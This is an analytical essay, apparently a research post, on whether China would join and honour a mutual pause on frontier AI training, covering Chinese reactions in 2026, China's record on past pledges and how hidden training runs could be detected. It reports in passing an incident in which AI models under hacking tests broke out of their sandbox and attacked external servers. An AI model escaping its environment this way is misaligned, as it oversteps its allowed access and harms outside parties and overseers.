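Supporters of a pause worried about opaque models, misuse, unemployment and threats to human existence. Opponents said that the benefits outweighed the harms, that China could develop and govern AI at the same time, or that nobody would actually stop. Some thought large models were overrated. The researchers' summary of the objections does not include the fear that the United States would use a pause to get further ahead, although this became the main Chinese complaint in 2026.

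The survey is weak evidence of what China as a whole thought. The researchers do not explain how they found their respondents, 92 percent of whom already knew about "giant AI models". Even a random sample of 566 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is larger than the gap between supporters and opponents. The percentages for people working on large models are consistent with a group of only 70, which would have a margin of about 12 points. The researchers also made at least one mistake, since they report that 0.15 percent of participants, less than one person, held an opinion about competition between nations.

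Still, the survey shows that some Chinese people who followed AI, including some who built it, supported a pause. It had no question about whether China should stop if the United States did, or keep going if the United States stopped alone.

### The official reply in September 2026

On September 14, two days after the essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development" of AI.

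News reports, such as Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026), treated this as a refusal. Guo's tone was dismissive, but in the remarks Xinhua quotes, Guo neither said that China would keep up its present pace whatever others did nor named any terms on which it would slow down.

On the Sunday between the essay and Guo's reply, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an essay of his own in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. He listed six AI risks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, describes them:

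- Hostile forces could use AI to fabricate political rumors and spread harmful information, which Chen said threatened China's political and ideological security.
- AI could find software flaws and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- AI could lead to espionage and leaks of data.
- The United States could use technology controls and monopolistic practices against China.
- Algorithms could make decisions in "social governance".
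- AI could change military operations.

Chen did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. Most of the risks he listed come from people and governments using AI against China, whereas supporters of a pause worry mainly about systems that nobody controls. A mutual pause would do little about the first risk he listed, political rumors, because existing models can already produce them cheaply.

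On cyber risk, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in what cyberattackers can do, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. If he is right, an American slowdown would make China safer. But that does not give Beijing a reason to join the slowdown, and Beijing might see a stronger Chinese model as the better defense.

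A day after Chen's essay, the Cyberspace Administration released the third version of its safety framework, which names "loss of control" as a core risk. The Chinese government was therefore warning about the danger that motivated Amodei's proposal, even though its foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering the same day.

State media were harsher than the ministry. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Three days later, the Global Times quoted Chinese experts who thought both the American company heads calling for a slowdown and the American officials rejecting one wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

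This mirrors the American objection, since each side expects the other to keep training. Some evidence against Ma's version has since appeared. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Amodei and Altman both disclosed on November 30 that their companies had slowed some internal work. A suspicious observer in Beijing could reply that neither company had stopped.

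The columnist Zhou Shuchun was more sympathetic in China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026). Zhou considered fears of AI outpacing human control "not entirely unfounded" and cited a July incident in which OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But as the headline suggests, Zhou wanted AI to be steered better rather than halted.

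### Refusing to slow down or refusing the terms

Besides asking China to slow down, Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". A Chinese official could reject this plan and still be willing to accept a pause on equal terms. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the plan raised an obvious question from Beijing's perspective: if Washington wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

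The September statements fit either position. Global Times attacked "containment provisions", which suggests that the terms mattered. But none of the officials quoted that month offered to slow down if Washington dropped the chip controls, as a government eager for a pause might have done. Such an offer would have weakened China's bargaining position days before Xi and Trump were due to meet, so its absence does not prove much.

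Chinese advisers gave a clearer refusal at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. Faisal, citing the South China Morning Post, quotes Gao as saying, "Development is paramount", and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao was objecting to slowing down itself, so changing the American chip rules would not answer the objection. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the speed of development, rather than a few company chiefs. Gong proposed strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation, under which companies can still innovate.

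Gao made one exception, allowing restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. These abilities are much of what worries people who want a pause. A regulator would need to identify such systems before they use these abilities, but Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If Xue is right, Gao's exception could justify caution about frontier training in general, though Gao did not draw that conclusion.

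On December 8, the foreign ministry got a question more relevant to a mutual pause. Amodei had said that "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China" would be worth doing, although he thought it very unlikely. Spokeswoman Mao Ning's reply was much milder than Guo's. She said governments must "accurately gauge the appropriate level of regulation" and promptly improve measures to stop AI from getting out of control, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). She also called for a global framework with broad consensus.

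Mao neither accepted nor rejected the idea. Her answer is consistent with the view that Beijing's objection in September was partly to the terms, but a diplomat can also call for "broad consensus" to put off a decision indefinitely.

### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

The strongest Chinese warning came between these two replies, on November 16, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an article about the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

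An intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement, usually means a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems at increasing speed. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The looser translation would weaken the claim about speed, but not the warning about AI's goals and human survival. The stronger translation fits better with what Qing says elsewhere, that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional evaluation methods can hardly predict the limits of their abilities.

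According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, but others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. On November 27, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning word for word on the journal's website. The editors evidently stood by the warning, but its repetition by the same institution adds little evidence about what the leadership thinks.

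In July, after the Hugging Face incident, Zhong Yan (2026) had already written on the same website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong cited both the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, and the skeptic Yann LeCun. Zhong concluded that people should speed up governance while they develop AI, and should on no account refuse to develop it.

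Qing does not call for a slowdown either. The article devotes far more space to gaps between rich and poor countries, slow and fragmented international rules, and rivalry between major powers. Qing blames "certain countries" for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls, and says the resulting distrust has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. In Qing's account, the chip controls are one reason there is no safety agreement, while Amodei treats them as part of a plan to get one.

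The remedies also appear in a second extract of November 27, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). It says governments should set red lines and keep AI under human control at all times, but should not impose a single model of regulation. It adds that since a full agreement is unlikely soon, they should build trust by first working together on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

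A mutual pause on frontier training would be among the most sensitive subjects, so this approach would leave it until late. A common ceiling on training could also look like the single model of regulation that the article rejects. But a limit on training could be one of the red lines if Beijing came to believe that larger training runs threatened human control.

### Cautious scientists and ambitious companies

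A few Chinese scientists have gone further than Qiushi. Yi Zeng told a People's Daily commentator that it was "better to slow down a bit" and make AI safe than to risk an irreversible disaster. China Daily published excerpts, which a Macau newspaper reprinted in February 2026 as Jin's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng was discussing superintelligence, not every frontier model, and thought that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent superintelligence from being developed recklessly. That duty would fall first on the United States, but it applies increasingly to China as Chinese models catch up.

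Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a large state-backed laboratory, also signed the 2023 letter. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defenses. When asked whether pushing both capability and safety was contradictory, he said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. He did not renounce the letter and even credited it, implausibly, with delaying GPT-5. His laboratory has not produced much safety research.

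Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants AI safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because equal progress makes a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Taken literally, the law would require developers to slow down whenever safety fell behind. Zhou uses it mainly to argue for more safety research, and his laboratory does a good deal of that research. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has proposed rigorous testing and supervision throughout research, development and use.

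Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed more specific limits on November 20. According to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), Fang would bar AI from rewriting its ultimate goals, setting up a self-expanding loop, widening its own permissions, or approving its own evolution. It could still make plans, use resources and tools, and improve itself. The limit on approving its own evolution matters most for a pause, because self-improvement could continue only as fast as people could review and approve each step. If they took the review seriously, this might slow development considerably without any fixed ceiling on compute.

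Chinese company leaders seem eager to build self-improving systems. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. In remarks leaked from a closed investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, showed he was devoted to building AGI. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe.

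Chorzempa adds that Chinese AI companies see themselves as fast followers. They expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and security, and they plan to build on that work. A company with this plan has little reason to stop for safety before the Americans do, and it would benefit from a pause in which Americans published what they learned.

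Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes, however, that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often expect a sudden intelligence explosion in software. Someone who expects slow progress has less reason to want an emergency halt, even if they accept that AI could eventually escape control. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret each incident as evidence that AGI is close, whereas China's leaders have not started from that assumption and value AI mainly for its uses across many industries.

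### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026. On September 26, after the first meeting, the two governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue, with the next session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

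They met again on November 19 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" but did not explain what these were. Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

Bessent described a military agreement, but no written statement released after the talks contained it, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In its account, China said instead that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Chinese commentators had used almost the same words since at least July, so the phrase was not much of a concession. It also does not specify which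 systems it covers, who would check them or what a country must do if it loses control.

Neither government announced a limit on training runs. The Commerce Department's rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the November meeting, so Lee's question about safety cooperation under chip controls remained unanswered. A dialogue and an incident channel could help the two sides work out whether a pause is possible, but they are far from an agreement to pause.

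### How much the statements prove

These statements support the objection to a unilateral pause. None of these officials, advisers or company leaders suggested that China would stop because the Americans had, and Gao and Gong argued directly against slowing down. Even Zeng, the most cautious of the scientists, spoke of shared responsibility and global cooperation.

The statements are less clear about whether China would accept a mutual pause. Governments that expect to negotiate rarely reveal the least they would accept. China has reason to sound reluctant, because the United States might offer chips in return if it badly wants a pause. China also has reason to sound concerned about safety, because it wants a leading role in writing global rules. Guo's hostile reply and Mao's milder one could both come from a government that has not decided.

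Statements to a domestic audience are somewhat more informative. Logogram points out that many of the scientists' warnings come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to be attempts to deceive foreigners. But scientists in China generally avoid contradicting the Party in public, and some repeat messages they have been told to promote. They have considerable freedom until the leadership settles on a position. The open disagreement between Zeng and Gao may therefore mean that Beijing has not yet ruled out slowing down, though it could also mean that nobody senior considers the idea serious enough to forbid.

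Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the September rejection probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent stance. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), he says Beijing's position "may well change" as Chinese companies see more evidence of potentially catastrophic risks in their own models.

Zhong's response to the Hugging Face incident gives some support to Singer's emphasis on China's own models. Zhong took the danger seriously but blamed it partly on America's market-led approach and low attention to safety. A reader who accepts that explanation can watch American models misbehave without concluding that Chinese developers should slow down, but would find a similar incident at DeepSeek or Moonshot harder to dismiss.

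Waiting for one has a drawback, though. If Chinese models trail by four to eight months, they may show the same dangerous abilities only after American developers have moved on to stronger systems. Chinese laboratories would also have to look for the danger and report it before any regulation required them to. Even Z.ai, which delayed GLM-5.3, held back only a model it had already trained, a much smaller sacrifice than not training the next one.

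## Has China kept comparable promises?

China has never promised to stop training AI models, so predictions about whether it would keep such a promise have to rely on its record with other promises. Four are similar enough to be useful: a pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking, a ban on an industrial chemical, a halt to nuclear tests, and an agreement to let foreign inspectors into civil nuclear sites. China's record on these is mixed, and the public evidence on two of them leaves much in dispute.

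### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, and to set up two working groups and a hotline. The United States had been threatening sanctions before Xi's visit, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, writes that the threat seemed to have worked. It also asks whether the pledge was a breakthrough or just a maneuver to avoid sanctions and save the summit.

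The promise did not cover spying for national security, and the word "knowingly" let each government disown its hackers. Both governments already denied stealing secrets for their companies, so the promise only restated their positions, as the EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* points out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, some observers doubted that the promise reflected the Chinese military's intentions.

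The agreement had no inspectors, so American intelligence agencies and private security companies had to notice intrusions and work out who was behind them. The law firm Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* warned that Washington might not want to publish its proof, because doing so could expose its intelligence sources. Without that proof, the public would have to take an accusation largely on trust.

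In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the 2015 pledge, so the pledge can explain only part of it. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with years of theft from technology companies. American officials said this broke the pledge. Beijing denied it. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on China, partly over hacking, so the threat of economic punishment may have become a much weaker deterrent.

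### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. It required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Governments report their own production, but scientists can also measure the gas in the air.

In 2018, scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2013. Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam makers using the chemical. They liked it because it was cheap and made good foam, according to VASA's *Rising CFC-11 emissions a result of commercial use in China*. In 2019, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used air measurements to trace large increases to eastern China, probably from new production (University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*). The increases there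 accounted for roughly half of the global rise, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*.

The method uses frequent readings from downwind stations, in this case on islands in South Korea and Japan, so the researchers did not need China's permission. A computer model uses wind patterns to calculate where each parcel of air has been, and the researchers then find the pattern of emissions that best explains the readings.

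UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) reproduces the Chinese government's own account of what inspectors found. One illegal plant, behind a seafood processing workshop in Liaoning Province, had 145 tons of raw material and no production records. Another was in an idle factory in Henan. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000.

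These discoveries were far too small to explain the measurements. China Daily reports that from 2010 to mid-2018, officials uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 metric tons. The extra emissions from eastern China peaked at about 8,000 tons a year, so the total seized was about 1 percent of the excess from one peak year.

In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Western and colleagues (2021) found that annual CFC-11 emissions from the region nonetheless fell by about 10,000 tons, to 5,000 tons in 2019, below the level before the illegal production began. They suggest that prompt reporting by scientists, and then action by China's government and industry, may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. The government probably does not deserve all the credit, since emissions of related chemicals suggest that production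 had started to decline in 2017 or 2018, possibly before the raids.

Beijing's more effective step may have been to monitor carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient of CFC-11, which only 16 Chinese companies produced as a by-product. From June 2019 the environment ministry kept supervisors at all 16, in two-week shifts, and required equipment that tracked output continuously. Ten makers of a related chemical also set up a hotline and offered up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production.

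The improvement seems to have lasted, at least for a related gas. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three stations inside China and found that the country's CFC-12 emissions fell by 72 percent between 2016 and 2024.

China has done worse with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and unwanted by-product covered by a later amendment to the same treaty. Eastern China produced about 40 percent of global emissions, which in 2023 were five times what countries had reported, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Factories can burn the gas for 30 to 60 cents per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent, and many Chinese plants had already received subsidies for incinerators. But the amendment requires countries to destroy it only "to the extent practicable", and sets no penalty for failing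 to. Chinese regulators drafted a strict standard in January 2024 but had not put it into effect more than a year later. Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor who worked on the draft, pointed to resistance from the plants: "The companies still complain." Emissions from eastern China did fall by 30 percent from 2019 to 2023, but this was far less than the amendment's supporters had expected.

### The halt to nuclear tests

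China carried out 45 known nuclear tests from 1964 to 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it cannot take effect until they and several other countries do. In the meantime, China says it is observing a moratorium on testing.

The treaty's preparatory organization in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions. The network can identify tests equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, according to CTBTO (2026). It has detected no Chinese test of that size since 1996. Inspections could settle disputes over smaller events, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force.

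On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a U.S. undersecretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as Washington's first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty. DiNanno said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In rock like that at China's Lop Nur site, this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons, far below what the network can reliably identify.

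The published evidence is weak. The network recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but could not determine what caused them. Their estimated locations were more than 100 kilometers from the test site, according to the Japanese institute JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the waves could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found the satellite images inconclusive. Washington may have better, unreleased intelligence, but The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the U.S. compliance report of April 2025 did not mention such a test.

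China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. By September, American officials were raising their suspicions with China in confidential talks, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). CNN then reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and that China had raised the idea first (CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)). China's foreign ministry denied that it was discussing such visits, according to the Russian outlet Vesti.

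China has therefore kept the part of this promise that outsiders can check. It is unknown whether China has kept the rest. The rest matters because tests with yields of a few hundred tons can help improve weapon designs.

### Civil nuclear inspections

An agreement in force since 1989 allows the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect some Chinese civil nuclear sites. The agency has regularly reported that the material it checked there remained in peaceful use.

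China's record on nuclear inspections is the cleanest of the four, but also the least informative. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets China have nuclear weapons, so the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections are not meant to stop it from building them. China chooses which sites to offer, and the agency inspects only a few of those. If China wanted more material for bombs, it could make it at sites it has not offered. China also used to publish annual figures for its civil plutonium under a voluntary arrangement, but it stopped after the 2016 figures.

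The inspections show that Beijing will accept foreign inspectors in a sensitive industry for decades. It would probably be less willing to accept them in its best AI data centers, because those centers may hold both commercial and military secrets.

### Cheating and losing control

A government can break a promise deliberately or by failing to make others keep it. The CFC-11 case looks like a failure of control. Small workshops hid from inspectors to save money, and there is no good evidence that Beijing wanted them to. A secret nuclear test would require an order from the state. Hacking falls in between, since military units, intelligence officers and contractors may steal secrets without new orders from the country's leaders.

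HFC-23 is harder to classify. Beijing knows which plants produce the gas but has not forced them to destroy it. Local governments can also shield companies that bring them growth. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

Compliance with a pause on frontier training would depend more on the state's decisions. A run at the level of GPT-4 needs something like ten thousand advanced chips for three months, which is too large an operation to hide in a small workshop. Few Chinese companies could attempt one, and Beijing knows all of them. Domestic rivals would also have good reason to report a company that broke the rules, much as the chemical makers paid for reports of illegal competitors. If a large forbidden run went on in China for months, the most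 likely explanation would be that someone senior had approved it or chosen to ignore it.

Beijing's lack of control over provinces and companies would matter more if the training limit were low or if better algorithms let smaller clusters produce dangerous models. A province might then protect a local AI company as Hebei protected its factories. Beijing could also order a covert training run and blame a rogue company if someone discovered it. An agreement would need to hold each government responsible for every large training run on its territory, without the loophole that the word "knowingly" left in the 2015 cyber agreement.

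### The American record, as seen from Beijing

A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to doubt an American promise to pause. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018 it withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, to which China was also a party, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. It joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and moved to leave again when Trump returned.

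Trump's first administration also withdrew from an arms control agreement, the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed observation planes over each other, and hinted that it might test nuclear weapons again, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*. Officials reportedly debated a test in 2020 to gain leverage in negotiations with Russia and China (Deep Cuts, *Preserving the Test Moratorium*, 2026). In October 2025, Trump said testing would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno's accusation came a little over three months later, one day after the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired (Hansler and Atwood, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). It is understandable that Beijing called the charge a pretext, even if the charge turns out to be true.

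The US administration has even threatened the monitoring that helps check whether other countries keep their promises. It asked Congress to halve the 2026 budget of NASA's Earth science division, which helps pay for five of the 16 stations in the network that tracks gases such as HFC-23.

Washington loosened its AI chip controls in December 2025 and tightened them again less than a year later. If it offered chips in return for a pause, Beijing would have to consider how long the offer would last. The telecom expert Ma Jihua suspects that American companies want others to slow down "while they keep running," and his suspicion has some basis in history.

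Most of these American reversals were open withdrawals, whereas Americans mainly accuse China of cheating in secret. Better detection would therefore reassure Washington but do little for a Chinese government that expects the next president to withdraw. After an open withdrawal, the other side at least knows that it can start training again. But the United States has far more compute and would probably gain more if both sides restarted at once. Beijing might therefore want a long notice period or limits on building data centers during the pause.

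### What the better cases have in common

| Promise | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Penalty for a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking | Partly, with secret intelligence | High for those who profited | Threat of US sanctions | Less hacking, then renewed accusations |
| No CFC-11 production | Yes, after about five years | Low | Embarrassment, possible loss of treaty funds | Broken by companies, then mostly repaired |
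| Destroy HFC-23 | Yes | Low | None | Some progress, far too little |
| No nuclear tests | Large tests yes, small ones often not | Moderate | Mostly diplomatic | No large tests detected, a small one alleged |
| Civil nuclear inspections | At selected sites | Very low | Mostly diplomatic | Kept |

Detection clearly helped with CFC-11, where foreign measurements came before the crackdown. HFC-23 is a reason not to rely on detection, because plants have resisted compliance even though it is cheap and everyone can see the emissions. CFC-11 was under a flat ban, so nobody could argue about whether the workshops were breaking it. In 2018 the treaty's members also considered involving the fund that pays for cleaner alternatives. This opened the way to financial penalties or more help, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. China's legal manufacturers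 also gained when illegal ones closed.

Four cases are not enough to estimate how likely China would be to keep a fifth promise, and a different selection could make its record look better or worse. For example, on the day of the hacking pledge, Xi also said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, but it later installed missiles there. Any such list also omits undetected cheating and can miss compliance, which rarely makes the news. China also had much less at stake in foam insulation than it would in frontier AI.

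A training pause could have a clear rule, such as a ceiling on compute, but China would have to give up much more to keep it than to keep any of these promises. Chinese chemical plants were able to hold off a rule that costs them cents per ton, so AI companies would surely fight one that kept them from training their next model. China's leaders would have to believe that the pause protected China too, and most of their public statements do not yet go that far.

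Penalties for breaking a pause would also need planning. In 2015, Washington could threaten sanctions it had not yet used. It has already restricted China's access to chips, so threatening to withhold them would add little unless it first relaxed the controls as part of the deal. It could then stop further deliveries, but it could not take back chips already delivered.

Detecting a violation quickly matters more for AI than it did for ozone. About five years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the first public report, and the ozone layer could tolerate the delay. China is four to eight months behind the United States in AI, so a covert training run would have to be detected within months to protect the American lead. A violation would also be harder to reverse. Beijing could dismantle a chemical plant and burn its stock, but someone could copy a trained model before inspectors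 arrived.

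## Could a secret Chinese training run be detected?

China could break a mutual pause by secretly training a forbidden model, either in a data center the other side knows about, on chips that are supposed to be doing something else, or in a data center the other side doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the problem the same way. Inspectors must check that a country's declared large uses of compute are what it claims and within the rules, and that it has no large undeclared ones.

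Declared sites are easier to check than undeclared ones because inspectors know where to go. To rule out undeclared sites, inspectors have to search the whole country, and their chances of success depend mostly on how large a prohibited training run has to be.

### How large a forbidden run would be

Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. If it reaches 40 percent of that speed in practice, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 chips for that long. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 40 megawatts.

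The table repeats this calculation for three existing models, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which set a ceiling above which training would be illegal. The table also includes the lowest and highest of these ceilings.

| Training run | FLOP | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
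| Lowest proposed ceiling | 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.6 MW |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 5,800 | 8 MW |
| GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 7 × 10^25 | 20,000 | 28 MW |
| The example above | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Highest proposed ceiling | 10^27 | 290,000 | 405 MW |

The largest American runs may now be well above 10^26 FLOP, though developers rarely publish the figure. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus, then the most powerful AI supercomputer, needed about 300 megawatts. On the same assumptions, a site of that size could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

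Better chips reduce these numbers. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, but could repeat the run with 5,800 of the newer chips in the example. Leading AI supercomputers have also become about 34 percent more energy-efficient each year. If that continues, the 40-megawatt run will need 17 megawatts in three years and 9 in five.

Better algorithms further reduce the chips and power a training run needs. A developer could now surpass GPT-4 by repeating the Kimi K2 Thinking run, which would take 1,200 chips and less than 2 megawatts. A developer can also use half as many chips for twice as long, although the run then has to stay secret for longer.

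### Checking declared data centers

Detailed work on this problem began with *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit 2023), which appeared in the same month as the open letter and whose title refers to a Google DeepMind model. Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to learn what a chip has been doing without seeing its owner's trade secrets.

Developers spread a large model over many chips, each of which holds some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the weights it holds and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that, in practice, no other data would produce. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. For each hash inspectors found on a chip, the developer would have to supply the transcript of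 the run it came from. Inspectors would then test whether the training described in the transcript would have produced those weights, and whether the run exceeded the limit.

Inspectors only need to examine a random sample of chips, because a single fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. In one of Shavit's examples, the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year might use only about 100 of them. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year, or 2.3 percent of the total, to have a 90 percent chance of catching the run within a month of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A run of 10^26 FLOP would involve ten times as many chips, so a tenth as many inspectors could find it.

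The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips. That would double these numbers, but the bureaucracy would still be manageable. Detecting a run a month after it ends may be too late, because the developer could already have copied the model. Shavit proposes sampling continuously and looking for runs that have reached some fraction of the limit.

It would be harder to make both governments trust the software. With enough effort, a state can defeat the built-in protections on chips in its own buildings. Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage this usually causes. Chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and the software cannot easily identify which jobs it should record. Until someone solves that problem, owners would have to exempt some of their chips, and the system could rule out forbidden runs only on the rest.

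Beijing would also have to trust security features that an American company designed, and Washington would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for anything built into a chip. They suggest two kinds of external device that engineers from both countries could examine before installation:

- Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange during a job, so that inspectors could compare it with what the owner says the chips were doing.
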